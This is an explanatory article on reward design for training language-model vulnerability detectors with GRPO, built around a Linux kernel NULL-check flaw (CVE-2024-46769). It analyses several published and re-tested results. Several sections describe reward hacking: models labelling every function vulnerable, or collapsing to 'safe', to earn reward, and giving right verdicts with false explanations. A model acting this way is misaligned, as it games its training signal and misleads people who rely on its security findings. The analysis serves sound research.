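# Coarse and fine-grained rewards in reinforcement learning for code and security judgement

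## Rewards, credit assignment and vulnerability detection

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt a task, giving each attempt a numerical score called the reward, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after the model has learned from a large body of text and usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates worked examples. Reinforcement learning requires only a way to score the model's responses, so, unlike with SFT, nobody has to write out the correct responses in advance.

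A computer can score a program by running it and comparing its output with the expected output. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or a test result, while a process reward also depends on the reasoning or steps that led to the answer. The difference matters because a model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning, which training may then strengthen along with the answer. This happens easily in vulnerability detection, the task of deciding whether code has a security flaw, because a yes-or-no answer will often be right by luck.

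### From prompt to update

The policy is the model being trained. A round of training starts with a prompt, such as a C function and the question of whether it contains a vulnerability. The policy writes several complete responses to the prompt, called rollouts. The rollouts differ because the policy picks each token (a word or a fragment of one) with some randomness. A reward function, which may be a fixed rule, a set of tests or another language model, then scores every rollout. Finally, an optimiser makes a small change to the policy's parameters, and the next round samples from the changed policy.

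A reward of +1 means little until one knows what the policy usually earns on that prompt. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, estimates the usual earnings with a second network, typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), dropped that network and used the average reward of the rollouts sampled for the same prompt. For a group of G rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, rollout *i* receives the advantage

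$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

In GRPO, a group of four rollouts with rewards +1, +1, −1 and −1 has a mean reward of 0 and a population standard deviation of 1, so the advantages are also +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update makes the tokens of the two good rollouts more likely and those of the two bad ones less likely. Rewards of 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1 would give a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.5 and the same advantages, because the advantages depend on how the rollouts in a group compare with one another and not on the scale of the rewards. Rarer outcomes get advantages of larger magnitude. With one success and three failures, the successful rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

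When all four rollouts earn the same reward, every numerator is zero, so every advantage is zero (implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). The group then contributes nothing to the update, whether all four responses were right or all were wrong. *From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026), a study of how to train language models for vulnerability detection, attributes such groups to functions that are extremely simple or extremely difficult for the policy. A reward can therefore influence GRPO only when it differs between responses to the same prompt.

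The full objective limits changes to the policy in two ways. It clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, so that a single update cannot gain by moving the probability too far. It also penalises the policy for drifting from a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* gave this penalty a weight of 0.04, but some teams leave it out, as Li and colleagues did by setting its weight to zero.

### Which responses deserve credit, and which parts of them

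*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) defines credit assignment as the problem of determining which actions are responsible for the rewards that follow. For a language model, this involves two separate decisions. The first is which responses to strengthen or weaken, and it depends on reward granularity (how finely the reward distinguishes between responses). The second is credit location (whether the reward applies to the whole response, a step, a line or a single token).

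When GRPO uses an outcome reward, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, which *DeepSeekMath* sets to the rollout's normalised reward. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states this as a theorem for rewards that depend only on the finished output, and describes the result as "inter-rollout credit" without "intra-rollout credit". If a rollout succeeds because of one correct step in the middle, the update reinforces the preamble and the filler as strongly as that step. *VeriGate* (2026) raises the same objection about reasoning steps and gives it as a reason to supervise them directly.

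Training can still work under this rule partly because rollouts overlap. Suppose all four rollouts in the example open with the same sentence restating the question. Two of them raise the probability of that sentence and two lower it, and if the rollouts are equally long, these changes cancel. For words that appear only in the successful rollouts, nothing cancels the increase. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows that when several rollouts begin with the same text, that text effectively receives the mean of their rewards. The paper also finds that such overlaps are very common in real training. The averaging ends where a rollout diverges from the others, and every token after that point carries the reward of the whole response, however many tokens remain.

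Giving every token equal credit causes more problems in longer responses. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, calls it a crude approximation that works for shorter responses. Responses to mathematical problems run from about 500 tokens to more than 30,000. Software agents, which alternate between writing and using tools, produce far more; in one setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such an agent fails because of one wrong command on its third turn, dozens of sensible later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

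Researchers can also change where credit is assigned. In a second variant of GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* calls process supervision, a trained model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later ones. If a rollout's three steps have normalised scores of +1, −1 and +0.5, their tokens have advantages of +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, so a single update can make the first step more likely and the second less likely. This variant changes two things at once, because it scores more than the answer and assigns credit to smaller parts of the rollout.

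Either change can be made without the other. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on models that answer questions about images, keeps one reward per response and changes only how credit is divided among the tokens. When the advantage is positive, tokens that depend more on the image and the question get a larger share. The weights average one within each response, so the total credit stays the same. When the advantage is negative, every token keeps the full penalty. Some code generation methods do something similar with individual lines of a program. A reward can also be based on a detailed assessment of the reasoning and still be a single number spread evenly over the response.

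### A missing check in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel contains a driver for the Intel controller that connects a computer to the flash memory chips holding its firmware. The driver's `intel_spi_populate_chip()` function registers the chips that the controller reports. In February 2024, the patch *spi* (Westerberg, 2024) added code to name the second chip. The code builds the name with `devm_kasprintf`, which reserves memory for text and returns its address. If no memory is available, `devm_kasprintf` returns NULL, an address that points to nothing. The new code stored the result and continued without checking it.

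The repair came on 30 August 2024, when Han (2024), in *spi*, a patch to the same file, inserted a check. Shortened, the repaired passage reads:

```c
pdata->name = devm_kasprintf(ispi->dev, GFP_KERNEL, ...);
if (!pdata->name)         /* added by the patch */
        return -ENOMEM;   /* added by the patch */
```

If the name is missing, the function now stops and returns the "out of memory" error code. Westerberg reviewed the fix to his own code within 90 minutes, and the maintainer accepted it the same day.

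The omission is easy to overlook. The repaired function, in the Android KVM copy of the kernel source, allocates memory in five places and checks the result each time. Before Han's patch, only the check for the name was missing. The function also never reads the name back. It stores the name in a larger structure and passes that structure on, so any failure would happen elsewhere.

The flaw is listed as CVE-2024-46769 in CVE, the public catalogue of individual known vulnerabilities. *CVE-2024-46769 Detail* (2024), its record in the United States' National Vulnerability Database, classifies it under CWE-476 (NULL pointer dereference) in CWE, a public hierarchy of weakness types. This category covers any use of a NULL address as if it pointed to something. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-46769* (2024), a Spanish counterpart of that record, rates the severity as medium (5.5) and lists the affected kernel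 versions as 6.9 up to but not including 6.10.10, along with early test versions of 6.11.

Because CWE is a hierarchy, one flaw can fit several categories of different breadth. In an example from Li and colleagues, CWE-416 (use of memory after its release) falls under CWE-825, which falls under still broader categories. Even the narrowest category does not identify the defect, since thousands of unrelated bugs could carry the label CWE-476. The root cause of CVE-2024-46769 is more specific: the code stored the return value of `devm_kasprintf` in `pdata->name` without checking it first.

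The NVD description repeats Han's commit message almost word for word, and neither text gives the later line where the kernel would use the empty pointer. Li and colleagues, who use this vulnerability as a case study, say it could cause a crash or undefined behaviour while the device starts up.

Suppose a policy writes four responses about the version of the function without the check. These responses are invented but typical. A reward on the label depends only on whether the response ends with the right verdict, "vulnerable", while a reward on the root cause depends on whether the explanation matches the known defect.

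| Response | Reward on label | Advantage | Reward on root cause | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable: result of `devm_kasprintf` unchecked | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1.73 |
| Vulnerable: result of `devm_kcalloc` unchecked (false, the code checks it) | +1 | +1 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Safe: all allocations checked | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Safe: no user input reaches the function | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.58 |

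Training with the label reward strengthens the false claim about `devm_kcalloc` exactly as much as the correct analysis, whereas the root-cause reward scores the two differently. A reward based on the CWE category would not have distinguished them, because an unchecked `devm_kcalloc` would also be a case of CWE-476.

Li and colleagues use a second language model as a judge to score root causes during training. The judge receives the policy's analysis along with the CVE description, the commit message and the patch. For vulnerable code, it labels the analysis correct, partially incorrect (the right verdict with the wrong cause) or incorrect. The reward is +1 for a correct analysis and −1 for a partially incorrect or incorrect one.

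This makes the reward finer-grained but does not change how credit is distributed within a response. The judge has explicit instructions to accept an analysis that finds the target vulnerability even if it also reports others. A response could identify the missing check, add two false alarms about other lines, and earn +1; all its tokens, including those in the false alarms, would then get the same positive advantage. In the second response of the table, any accurate sentences about how the driver registers its chips would get the same penalty as the false claim. Li and colleagues write that root-cause judgements give "more reliable credit assignment", which is a fair description at the level of whole responses. Within a response, GRPO still gives the sentence that identifies the bug the same credit as the sentences around it. This is true of all four rewards that they compared on one detector,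 including the most detailed, because each reduces to a single number per response.

### Why running a test does not settle the matter

A reward for a generated program can come from running it. For example, running a sorting function on a hundred lists shows whether it sorts them. Tests can miss errors, but they check the generated program directly. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, classes writing programs from descriptions as a task with an executable check that takes little compute. It classes vulnerability detection and repair as "limited or non-executable", and finds that detection methods rely on annotated labels instead.

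Practical obstacles account for some of this. Li and colleagues note that vulnerabilities are hard to reproduce and depend on specific software versions, which makes it difficult to assemble thousands of them with the environments needed to run them. To trigger CVE-2024-46769, for example, a tester would need an affected kernel and a suitable Intel controller, or a simulation of one, that reports two flash chips, because the function returns early when there is only one. The tester would also have to make the system run out of memory exactly when the driver allocates space for a short name, and not at any of the four other allocations.

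Even a perfectly reproduced crash shows only that the code is defective, not whether the detector's written analysis gives the right reason. A crash would also be consistent with the response that blamed `devm_kcalloc`, and a computer can't execute a sentence such as "the returned pointer may be NULL" to check it. A tester could ask the detector for something runnable, such as an input that triggers the bug, but that is a different and much harder task. To grade a written analysis, the trainer has to compare it with something already known about the code. This can be a stored label, which is easy to check against but crude, or the description and patch of the original vulnerability, which a judge has to interpret.

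### Scoring a detector on both versions of the code

The patch can also be used to test a detector. A vulnerable function and its repaired version form a patch pair, and the two often differ by a line or two, as they do here. A detector that recognizes the defect should report it only in the vulnerable version. If it relies instead on the general look of the code, for example by flagging any driver that handles many pointers, it will tend to give both versions the same verdict.

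Ordinary accuracy hides that failure. In a dataset made of patch pairs, a detector that calls everything safe is right half the time. Li and colleagues therefore measure detectors mainly by P-Pass@1, short for Pairwise Pass@1. For each patch pair they sample eight response pairs, each consisting of one response to the vulnerable version and one to the repaired version. A response pair counts as correct ($p_{i,j} = 1$) only if the detector finds the target vulnerability in the vulnerable version and recognises its absence in the repaired one. Otherwise $p_{i,j} = 0$. For N patch pairs,

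$$\text{P-Pass@1} = \frac{1}{8N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{8} p_{i,j}$$

If a detector gets three of eight response pairs right on one patch pair and none of eight on another, its P-Pass@1 across the two is 3/16, or 18.75%. A detector that calls everything safe scores zero. One that judges each version correctly 60% of the time, independently, scores only 36%. Before additional training, Qwen3-4B, the small open model that Li and colleagues used as their policy, scored 7.45%. In 87.61% of response pairs, it found the target vulnerability in neither version.

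P-Pass@1 is lenient about some false alarms. The dataset records whether the target vulnerability is present, but not what other flaws the code may contain. Li and colleagues therefore accept a response as correct if it reports a different problem in the repaired function, and they acknowledge that this gives an upper bound on precision. A detector could raise a false alarm on every repaired function and still score well, as long as it never reports the original vulnerability there. The score also depends on the judge that decides whether an explanation matches the root cause.

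Li and colleagues also tried P-Pass@1 as a filter for training data. Because GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses with identical rewards, they dropped every patch pair on which the fine-tuned policy had got all eight response pairs right or all eight wrong. With the training examples in random order, filtering lowered the trained detector's P-Pass@1 on the test set from 18.77% to 16.02%. They conclude that the filter discarded valuable data. This may have happened because GRPO forms its groups from responses to one version of a function, whereas P-Pass@1 scores the two versions together. Suppose that two of eight responses find the bug in the vulnerable version, but the responses paired with them wrongly report it in the repaired version too. All eight response pairs then count as wrong and the filter drops the patch pair, even though GRPO could have learned from the two successes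 and six failures on the vulnerable version.

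## A detector rewarded for correct labels

The easiest reward to compute for a vulnerability detector comes from comparing its verdict with a stored label. Simoni, Fontana and colleagues (2025) built a training method on that comparison in *Improving LLM Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, adding points for the form of a response and for what they call its reasoning.

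The detector was trained with reinforcement learning because the available datasets contain only labels, with no worked explanations for a model to imitate. Prompting alone gave erratic results. Two LLaMA models (open models from Meta) called almost every function vulnerable when asked only for a verdict. But the larger one found only 6% of the vulnerable functions in one dataset when asked to reason first.

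### What the reasoning score measures

The training prompt instructs the model to summarise the code, check it for vulnerabilities and state whether it is secure. The model then gives its final answer in one of two fixed sentences. A response earns 4 points for following this format and 4 for the correct answer, with no partial credit for either.

The reasoning score has two parts. The first is a bonus for length. For an explanation of *n* tokens,

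$$\text{LengthBonus}(n) = 5 \cdot \frac{\log(n+1)}{\log(2001)}$$

An explanation of 100 tokens earns about 3.0 points and one of 1,000 tokens about 4.5, because each extra token adds less to the reward than the one before. Simoni and colleagues write that this discourages overly long explanations, but the formula never subtracts points for length.

The second part compares the last reasoning step, which states whether the code is secure, with the final answer, using word overlap and the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the texts' meaning). A step that merely restates the answer lowers the reward by 2 points, and one that adds information raises it by 1. If the similarity is below 0.4, the response counts as incoherent and its total reward is zero.

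Neither part of the reasoning score compares the explanation with the real vulnerability. In effect, the score measures whether the explanation has some length and agrees with the model's own verdict. The middle step, where the model names the flaw, counts only through its length. For the Intel driver function, a response that identifies `devm_kcalloc` as the flaw would score as high as an equally long response that identifies the missing check on `devm_kasprintf`.

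### Changing the weights to prevent reward hacking

Simoni and colleagues combined format and reasoning into one score, *F*, and kept correctness as a second, *C*. At first they weighted the two equally. LLaMA 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B learned the format but labelled every function vulnerable, so their accuracy on a balanced test set was 50%. The paper calls this reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

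The point values made this possible. If the parts of *F* add up, a well-formatted response of 1,000 tokens with the wrong verdict and a bonus for added information has a weighted total of about 4.8, while a correct response of 100 tokens that restates its answer gets about 4.5. And because GRPO learns only from differences within a group, a policy that gives the same verdict in every response to a prompt can learn only from form and length. The policy had lost useful feedback on its verdicts more than it had found a way to score well, since on balanced data a constant verdict earns no more correctness points than a coin flip would.

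The remedy was to emphasise format early in training and correctness later. The method rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 within each group of responses and combines them as

$$r_i = \alpha \hat{F}_i + (1-\alpha)\hat{C}_i$$

The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0.9 and stays there until the average format score over the last three groups exceeds 3 out of 4. It then becomes 0.9 minus 0.2 times that average, with a floor of 0.2. $\alpha$ therefore drops from 0.9 to just under 0.3 as soon as the average passes 3, although Simoni and colleagues describe the reduction as gradual. From then on, correctness has at least 70% of the weight, and a response with the wrong verdict can no longer outscore one with the right verdict.

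The method then raises each combined score to the power 1.5 and applies a softmax, which turns the scores in a group into positive shares that add up to one. A response's advantage is its share minus the group average. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, but Simoni and colleagues left out this step to reduce a bias related to the difficulty of the question.

Among responses with the right verdict, credit still depends on format and length. Suppose the four invented responses about the Intel driver are generated when $\alpha$ is 0.2. All four have the right format, and the false explanation is the longest while the true one is the shortest.

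| Response | $\hat{F}$ | $\hat{C}$ | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable: `devm_kasprintf` unchecked (true) | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | +0.05 |
| Vulnerable: `devm_kcalloc` unchecked (false) | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | +0.15 |
| Safe: all allocations checked | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| Safe: no user input reaches the function | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.10 |

The false explanation gets about three times the credit of the true one. Even a small difference in length can produce this result, because the rescaling stretches it to the full range from 0 to 1.

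The trained models did not become wordier. On one test set, the explanations behind LLaMA 8B's correct verdicts averaged about 340 tokens after GRPO, versus about 600 for the comparison model. Simoni and colleagues take this as a sign of more focused reasoning, but token counts don't measure whether the explanations were true.

### Gains on three datasets

Simoni and colleagues trained the models on 80% of DiverseVul, a collection of 18,945 vulnerable and 330,492 non-vulnerable functions, and tested them on the rest. During training, they sampled 12 responses per prompt. They also tested on two datasets not used in training. BigVul contains C and C++ functions gathered from the CVE database and linked code repositories. CleanVul has 8,203 functions in six programming languages, labelled by an automated pipeline whose makers found its labels to be 90.6% correct. All the test sets were balanced,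 so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for the untrained model with the prompt chosen as its baseline, then after SFT, then after GRPO.

| Model | DiverseVul | CleanVul | BigVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 52 / 50 / 67 | 57 / 49 / 57 | 59 / 51 / 64 |
| LLaMA 3B | 45 / 53 / 58 | 53 / 51 / 60 | 51 / 51 / 55 |
| LLaMA 8B | 45 / 62 / 62 | 50 / 50 / 58 | 51 / 52 / 62 |

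GRPO beat SFT in eight of the nine comparisons and tied in the other. Much of the gain came from recognising safe code. On DiverseVul, Qwen labelled 7% of the safe functions as safe after SFT and 61% after GRPO. The GRPO models also did better than the SFT models on JavaScript, Python and Java, although they had not trained on those languages.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. The SFT models learned to give a verdict without reasoning, while the GRPO models wrote an analysis first, so the gain could come from the algorithm, the written analysis or both. None of the reported ablations (runs with one component removed or changed) removes the reasoning score, so its contribution is unknown.

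Some of the figures also conflict. On BigVul, LLaMA 8B supposedly labelled 59% of the safe functions and 91% of the vulnerable ones correctly after GRPO. On a balanced set, those rates would give an accuracy of 75%, but the paper reports 62%. The SFT result for the same model on DiverseVul has a similar discrepancy, so the tie there may not be exact.

The labels may also be unreliable. Simoni and colleagues describe DiverseVul's labels as highly precise, but Li and colleagues list both DiverseVul and BigVul among the datasets without accurate labels. Any labelling error makes a label-based reward wrong. If a safe function is labelled "vulnerable", training penalises the responses that correctly judge it safe.

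Simoni and colleagues examined the explanations after training. They embedded the step in which the model looks for vulnerabilities and measured its similarity to the official description of the function's CWE category. The average similarity rose for Qwen and LLaMA 8B in all three of the most common categories in DiverseVul. For out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125), for example, Qwen's average rose from 35 to 42 on a scale where 100 means identical. LLaMA 3B improved on one category, stayed about the same on another and got slightly worse on the third.

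The models never saw CWE labels during training, so this is some evidence that their explanations moved closer to the right type of flaw. It is only weak evidence that the explanations identified the specific defect, because the true and the false claim about the Intel driver would both resemble the description of NULL pointer dereference.

### A re-test that scores root causes

Li and colleagues later trained Qwen3-4B with this method, under the name MARCO. On P-Pass@1, the untrained model scored 7.45%, the MARCO model 11.52% and a model trained with SFT alone 14.95%. On P-Pass@8, the share of patch pairs on which at least one of eight response pairs is correct, they scored 22.23%, 27.51% and 34.62% respectively. In 85.51% of response pairs, the MARCO model found the target vulnerability in neither version of the code.

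Li and colleagues conclude that the coarse reward misled training. They have a stake in that conclusion because they propose a competing method, and they did not test the original detectors. In *VULPO*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, explain that Simoni and colleagues had released no trained weights and did not reply to an inquiry, so the team reproduced the method as best it could. The two papers give identical MARCO scores, which suggests that the scores come from a single run.

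The re-test also required a skill that the original method did not train. A MARCO response could earn full correctness points for the label "vulnerable" and still fail the re-test for naming the wrong cause. The re-test is therefore a fair measure of whether label rewards teach a model to find root causes, but not of how well the method does what it was trained to do.

SFT had an advantage too. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a much larger model, wrote its training examples, and a judge kept only those whose explanation matched the known root cause. The SFT model therefore learned from examples filtered by the criterion the test used, whereas MARCO's reward contained no information about causes. The 3.4-point gap between them reflects the training examples as well as the reward.

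The interpretation of MARCO's score depends on where its training began. The original method has no SFT stage, and *VULPO* names Qwen3-4B as the common base for all the trained methods. If MARCO started directly from Qwen3-4B, the label reward raised P-Pass@1 by about 4 points, a relative gain of more than half. The reward would then be a weak way to teach root causes, but not a harmful one. Stronger evidence of harm comes from separate runs in which Li and colleagues applied label and CWE rewards to a model that had already gone through SFT, and its performance fell.

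### Correct labels with wrong causes

Counting how many correctly labelled responses also give the right cause shows what a label reward would reinforce. Li and colleagues did this for 400 responses from the untrained Qwen3-4B, and *VULPO* did it for 6,560 responses from DeepSeek-R1-0528. In both studies, a judge model compared the explanations with the known root cause. The counts below are calculated from the percentages the papers give for the causes.

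| | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code correctly labelled "vulnerable" | 138 | 5,527 |
| Correct CWE | 16 | 1,907 |
| Correct CWE but wrong cause | 9 (56.3%) | about 273 (14.3%) |
| Wrong CWE | 122 | 3,620 |
| Wrong CWE but right cause | 8 (6.6%) | about 272 (7.5%) |
| Right cause, whatever the CWE | 15 | about 1,906 |

Of the 138 responses in which Qwen3-4B gave the correct label, 15 (about 11%) also had the right cause. Seven of those 15 had the right CWE too. For DeepSeek-R1-0528, the share with the right cause is about 34%. These shares do not depend on how strictly CWE categories are matched, because they count every right cause whether or not the CWE was also right.

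The figure for Qwen3-4B is imprecise because it is based on only 138 correct labels, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 17%. "Wrong cause" means only that the explanation did not match the catalogued vulnerability, so some of these responses may have described another real flaw. Even so, most of the responses that would earn a label reward did not identify the catalogued vulnerability.

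The table also suggests why such a reward is noisier for a weaker model. A weak model can get many labels right by guessing "vulnerable", but finding the defect requires understanding the code. As ability falls, correct causes therefore become rarer much faster than correct labels. Out of nine correctly labelled responses, about one from Qwen3-4B would identify the right cause, compared with about three from DeepSeek-R1-0528. For Qwen3-4B, a label reward would therefore strengthen about eight explanations that missed the known defect for every one that found it.

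If training makes the verdict "vulnerable" more likely on vulnerable code, it makes correct explanations more likely along with false ones. The increase in correct explanations may be how MARCO improved on the untrained model.

Patch pairs can also filter out some of the noise. The claim that `devm_kcalloc` goes unchecked is false of both versions of the Intel driver function. A policy that repeats it is rewarded on the vulnerable version and penalised on the repaired one, and over many pairs these tend to cancel. An explanation based on the check that the vulnerable version actually lacks earns the reward without the penalty, because the repaired code gives no grounds for it. A label reward can therefore favour the correct explanation in the long run, but only if the policy produces it often enough for the difference to show, which a weak model rarely does.

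Li and colleagues' dataset consists entirely of patch pairs. DiverseVul has about 17 times as many non-vulnerable functions as vulnerable ones, so a random balanced sample would rarely include the repaired version of a given vulnerable function. If the re-test trained MARCO on the full set of pairs, MARCO had a better chance of learning root causes from the label reward than it did in the original training.

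## Four rewards compared on the same detector

In the re-test of Simoni and colleagues' method, the models differed in their training examples as well as their rewards, so several explanations of the results remained possible. Li and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment, in which they trained the same detector with GRPO under four different rewards.

The four rewards score progressively more of the response: the verdict, the CWE category, the root cause, and the items on a checklist written for each function. Li and colleagues conclude that judging only the verdict or the category misleads training, while judging the cause improves the detector. Their results support much of this, but the rewards also differed in how they treated repaired code, which may explain part of the outcome.

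### The detector and its data

The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with SFT and then GRPO. The training set has 15,594 C and C++ functions in 7,797 patch pairs, and the test set has 985 pairs. Li and colleagues split the data by repair date so that the detector would not train on later fixes than those it was tested on. A function averages 729 tokens and comes with about 1,270 tokens of context, such as type definitions and the code of the functions it calls.

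GRPO did much worse when it started from Qwen3-4B directly, without SFT. This makes sense because the reward depends on finding the root cause, and a policy that almost never finds it gets the same reward for almost all its responses. Too much SFT also hurt. After five passes over the worked examples, the policy's responses were less varied, so GRPO had fewer distinct responses to compare. Li and colleagues started their released GRPO detector from a model trained for three passes.

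### What each reward checks

The **label reward** gives +1 if the verdict matches the stored label and −1 if it doesn't. It omits the format and length points that Simoni and colleagues used.

The **CWE reward** gives +1 if the detector names the stored category or its direct parent or child in the CWE hierarchy. If the stored category is CWE-416, its parent CWE-825 also counts, but broader categories such as CWE-119 earn −1. A response can list several categories, and one match is enough. The rule can still reject a correct analysis. For example, a response that classifies the missing check in the Intel driver as CWE-252 (unchecked return value) would earn −1, because CWE-252 is a sibling of the stored category, CWE-476.

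Under the **root-cause reward**, a judge gives +1 on a vulnerable function only if the analysis names the known cause. On a repaired function, the judge gives −1 if the analysis reports that same cause and +1 otherwise, even if it reports a different flaw.

The **specification reward** adds a checklist for each function, which a language model writes in advance from the CVE text and the patch. For the Intel driver, a checklist might ask whether the analysis reports a NULL pointer dereference, cites the line that stores the result of `devm_kasprintf`, and explains that the allocation can fail without the code noticing. The judge scores these three items, and the reward combines them:

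$$R = 0.4\,R_{\text{type}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{location}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

The type score is +1 or −1, and location and reasoning count only if the type is right. A response with the wrong type gets −0.4, one with only the right type gets 0.4, and one that satisfies the whole checklist gets 1. The judge can give partial credit for location and reasoning, for example when a response names the right variable without quoting the line, or quotes a huge block of code that includes the line. For a repaired function, the checklist requires the response to avoid reporting the old flaw, cite the code that fixed it and explain why that code is now safe.

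The location item suits repairs that remove code better than repairs that only add it. The model writing the checklist is instructed to take the insecure code from the lines that the patch removed. Han's patch to the Intel driver only added a check, so the model would have to pick a nearby line itself.

Li and colleagues place the four rewards on a scale from coarse to fine, but only the specification reward has intermediate grades. The label, CWE and root-cause rewards are all either +1 or −1. The root-cause reward differs from the label reward in which responses get +1.

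### Eight responses to one vulnerable function

Suppose the detector generates eight responses about one vulnerable function. One gives the correct cause and cites the line, another gives the correct cause without the line, and a third gives the correct CWE category but the wrong cause. Two more label the function "vulnerable" but get both the category and the cause wrong. The last three label it "safe".

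If the two responses with the right cause also name the right type, and the judge gives no partial credit, the specification scores are 1, 0.8 and 0.4 for the first three responses and −0.4 for each of the other five. Their mean is 0.025 and their population standard deviation is about 0.57. The table gives the advantages under all four rewards.

| Response | Label | CWE | Root cause | Specification |
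|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right cause, line cited | +0.77 | +1.29 | +1.73 | +1.71 |
| Right cause, no line | +0.77 | +1.29 | +1.73 | +1.36 |
| Right CWE, wrong cause | +0.77 | +1.29 | −0.58 | +0.66 |
| "Vulnerable", wrong CWE and cause (two responses) | +0.77 | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.75 |
| "Safe" (three responses) | −1.29 | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.75 |

With the label reward, only 40% of the positive credit goes to responses that found the cause. The CWE reward raises this share to 67% and the root-cause reward to 100%. The share falls to 82% with the specification reward, because a lucky guess of the type still receives +0.66. The specification reward makes more distinctions than the root-cause reward, but it also gives more credit to wrong explanations.

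Whether the specification reward reinforces a lucky guess depends on the other responses in the group. A lucky guess scores 0.4, which is above average when most responses fail and below average when most succeed. If six of the eight responses named the cause without the line, one guessed the type and one answered "safe", the average would be 0.6 and the lucky guess would get a negative advantage. The specification reward therefore reinforces lucky guesses while the detector is weak and starts to discourage them as it improves. Under the label and CWE rewards, a lucky guess gets the same credit as a correct analysis, however good the detector becomes.

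Rewarding a partly right answer may also help. If none of the eight responses names the cause, the root-cause reward is −1 for all of them and the detector learns nothing from that function under GRPO. If only one of them names the right type, the specification reward gives that response an advantage of about +2.65. This might move the detector towards the right analysis, or it might only teach it to guess common types. Groups in which no response names the cause were probably frequent, since Li and colleagues found that their training pairs were heavily skewed towards the hardest ones.

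### How the four runs ended

In the training curves, the detector improved with the root-cause and specification rewards. With the label reward, it ended up worse than the SFT model it started from. With the CWE reward, it collapsed into calling nearly every function safe.

Another version of the same paper reports final F1 scores for the four rewards, and these do not show the collapse. F1 combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of responses to vulnerable functions that find the known flaw. Precision is the share of reports of that flaw that concern the vulnerable version rather than the repaired one. A detector that calls everything safe has zero recall, so its F1 is also zero.

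| Training | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 28.26 |
| SFT, then label reward | 22.24 |
| SFT, then CWE reward | about 2% above SFT |
| SFT, then root-cause reward | 34.36 |
| SFT, then specification reward | 35.98 |

Li and colleagues put the loss from the label reward at 27.1%, but the fall from 28.26 to 22.24 is 21%. They seem to have divided the difference by the lower score. This doesn't change the ranking.

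In both versions, the label reward did harm and the root-cause and specification rewards helped. The CWE reward caused a collapse in one version and a slight improvement in the other. A different run or a change in the reward's implementation could explain the difference. The safest reading is that training on CWE categories sometimes collapses.

The specification-trained detector scored 7.7 points higher than the SFT model, and the detector trained with the root-cause reward scored 6.1 points higher. Most of the gain therefore came when Li and colleagues changed what the binary reward judged. Adding intermediate grades brought much less.

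The harm from the label reward is clearer here than in the MARCO re-test because the detector started with an ability it could lose. It had learned from SFT examples that identified the right cause. During GRPO, the label reward gave explanations with the right cause no advantage over others with the same verdict. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the reward reinforcing correct labels that the detector had reached through flawed reasoning.

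### Why a detector might call everything safe

The collapse is easier to understand from the average reward. Half of the training functions are vulnerable and half are repaired. Let *p* be the share of responses to vulnerable functions that earn +1, and *q* the share of responses to repaired functions that earn +1. All other responses earn −1, so the average reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2p-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2q-1) = p + q - 1$$

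A detector that always says "safe" has *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, and its average reward is 0. To do better, a detector must earn rewards on vulnerable functions more often than it incurs penalties on repaired ones.

This condition is hard for a weak detector to meet under the CWE reward. In 400 responses to vulnerable functions, the untrained Qwen3-4B gave the correct label 138 times and the correct category 16 times, so its *p* is 34.5% under the label reward and 4% under the CWE reward. If the model can't tell the two versions of a function apart and so gives the same answers about the repaired one, *q* depends on whether the CWE reward penalises every report of a flaw in repaired code (a strict rule) or only reports in the same category as the old flaw (a lenient rule).

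| Reward | *p* | *q* | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 34.5% | 65.5% | 0 |
| CWE, strict rule | 4% | 65.5% | about −0.3 |
| CWE, lenient rule | 4% | 96% | 0 |
| Any of these, always answering "safe" | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Under the strict rule, the model would lose about 0.3 per response by reporting flaws, and could avoid that loss by answering "safe". The rule would penalise almost every report on a repaired function but reward only about one in nine reports on a vulnerable one.

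GRPO would add to the imbalance. If the responses in a group of eight were independent, about 72% of the groups for vulnerable functions would contain no correct category. Every response in these groups would earn −1, so the groups would have no effect on training. About 97% of the groups for repaired functions would contain both verdicts, and each of these groups would make "safe" more likely. More than three quarters of the groups that affected training would therefore push the detector towards "safe". The SFT model that entered GRPO was better than the untrained one, so the real push was probably weaker, but it would have been in the same direction.

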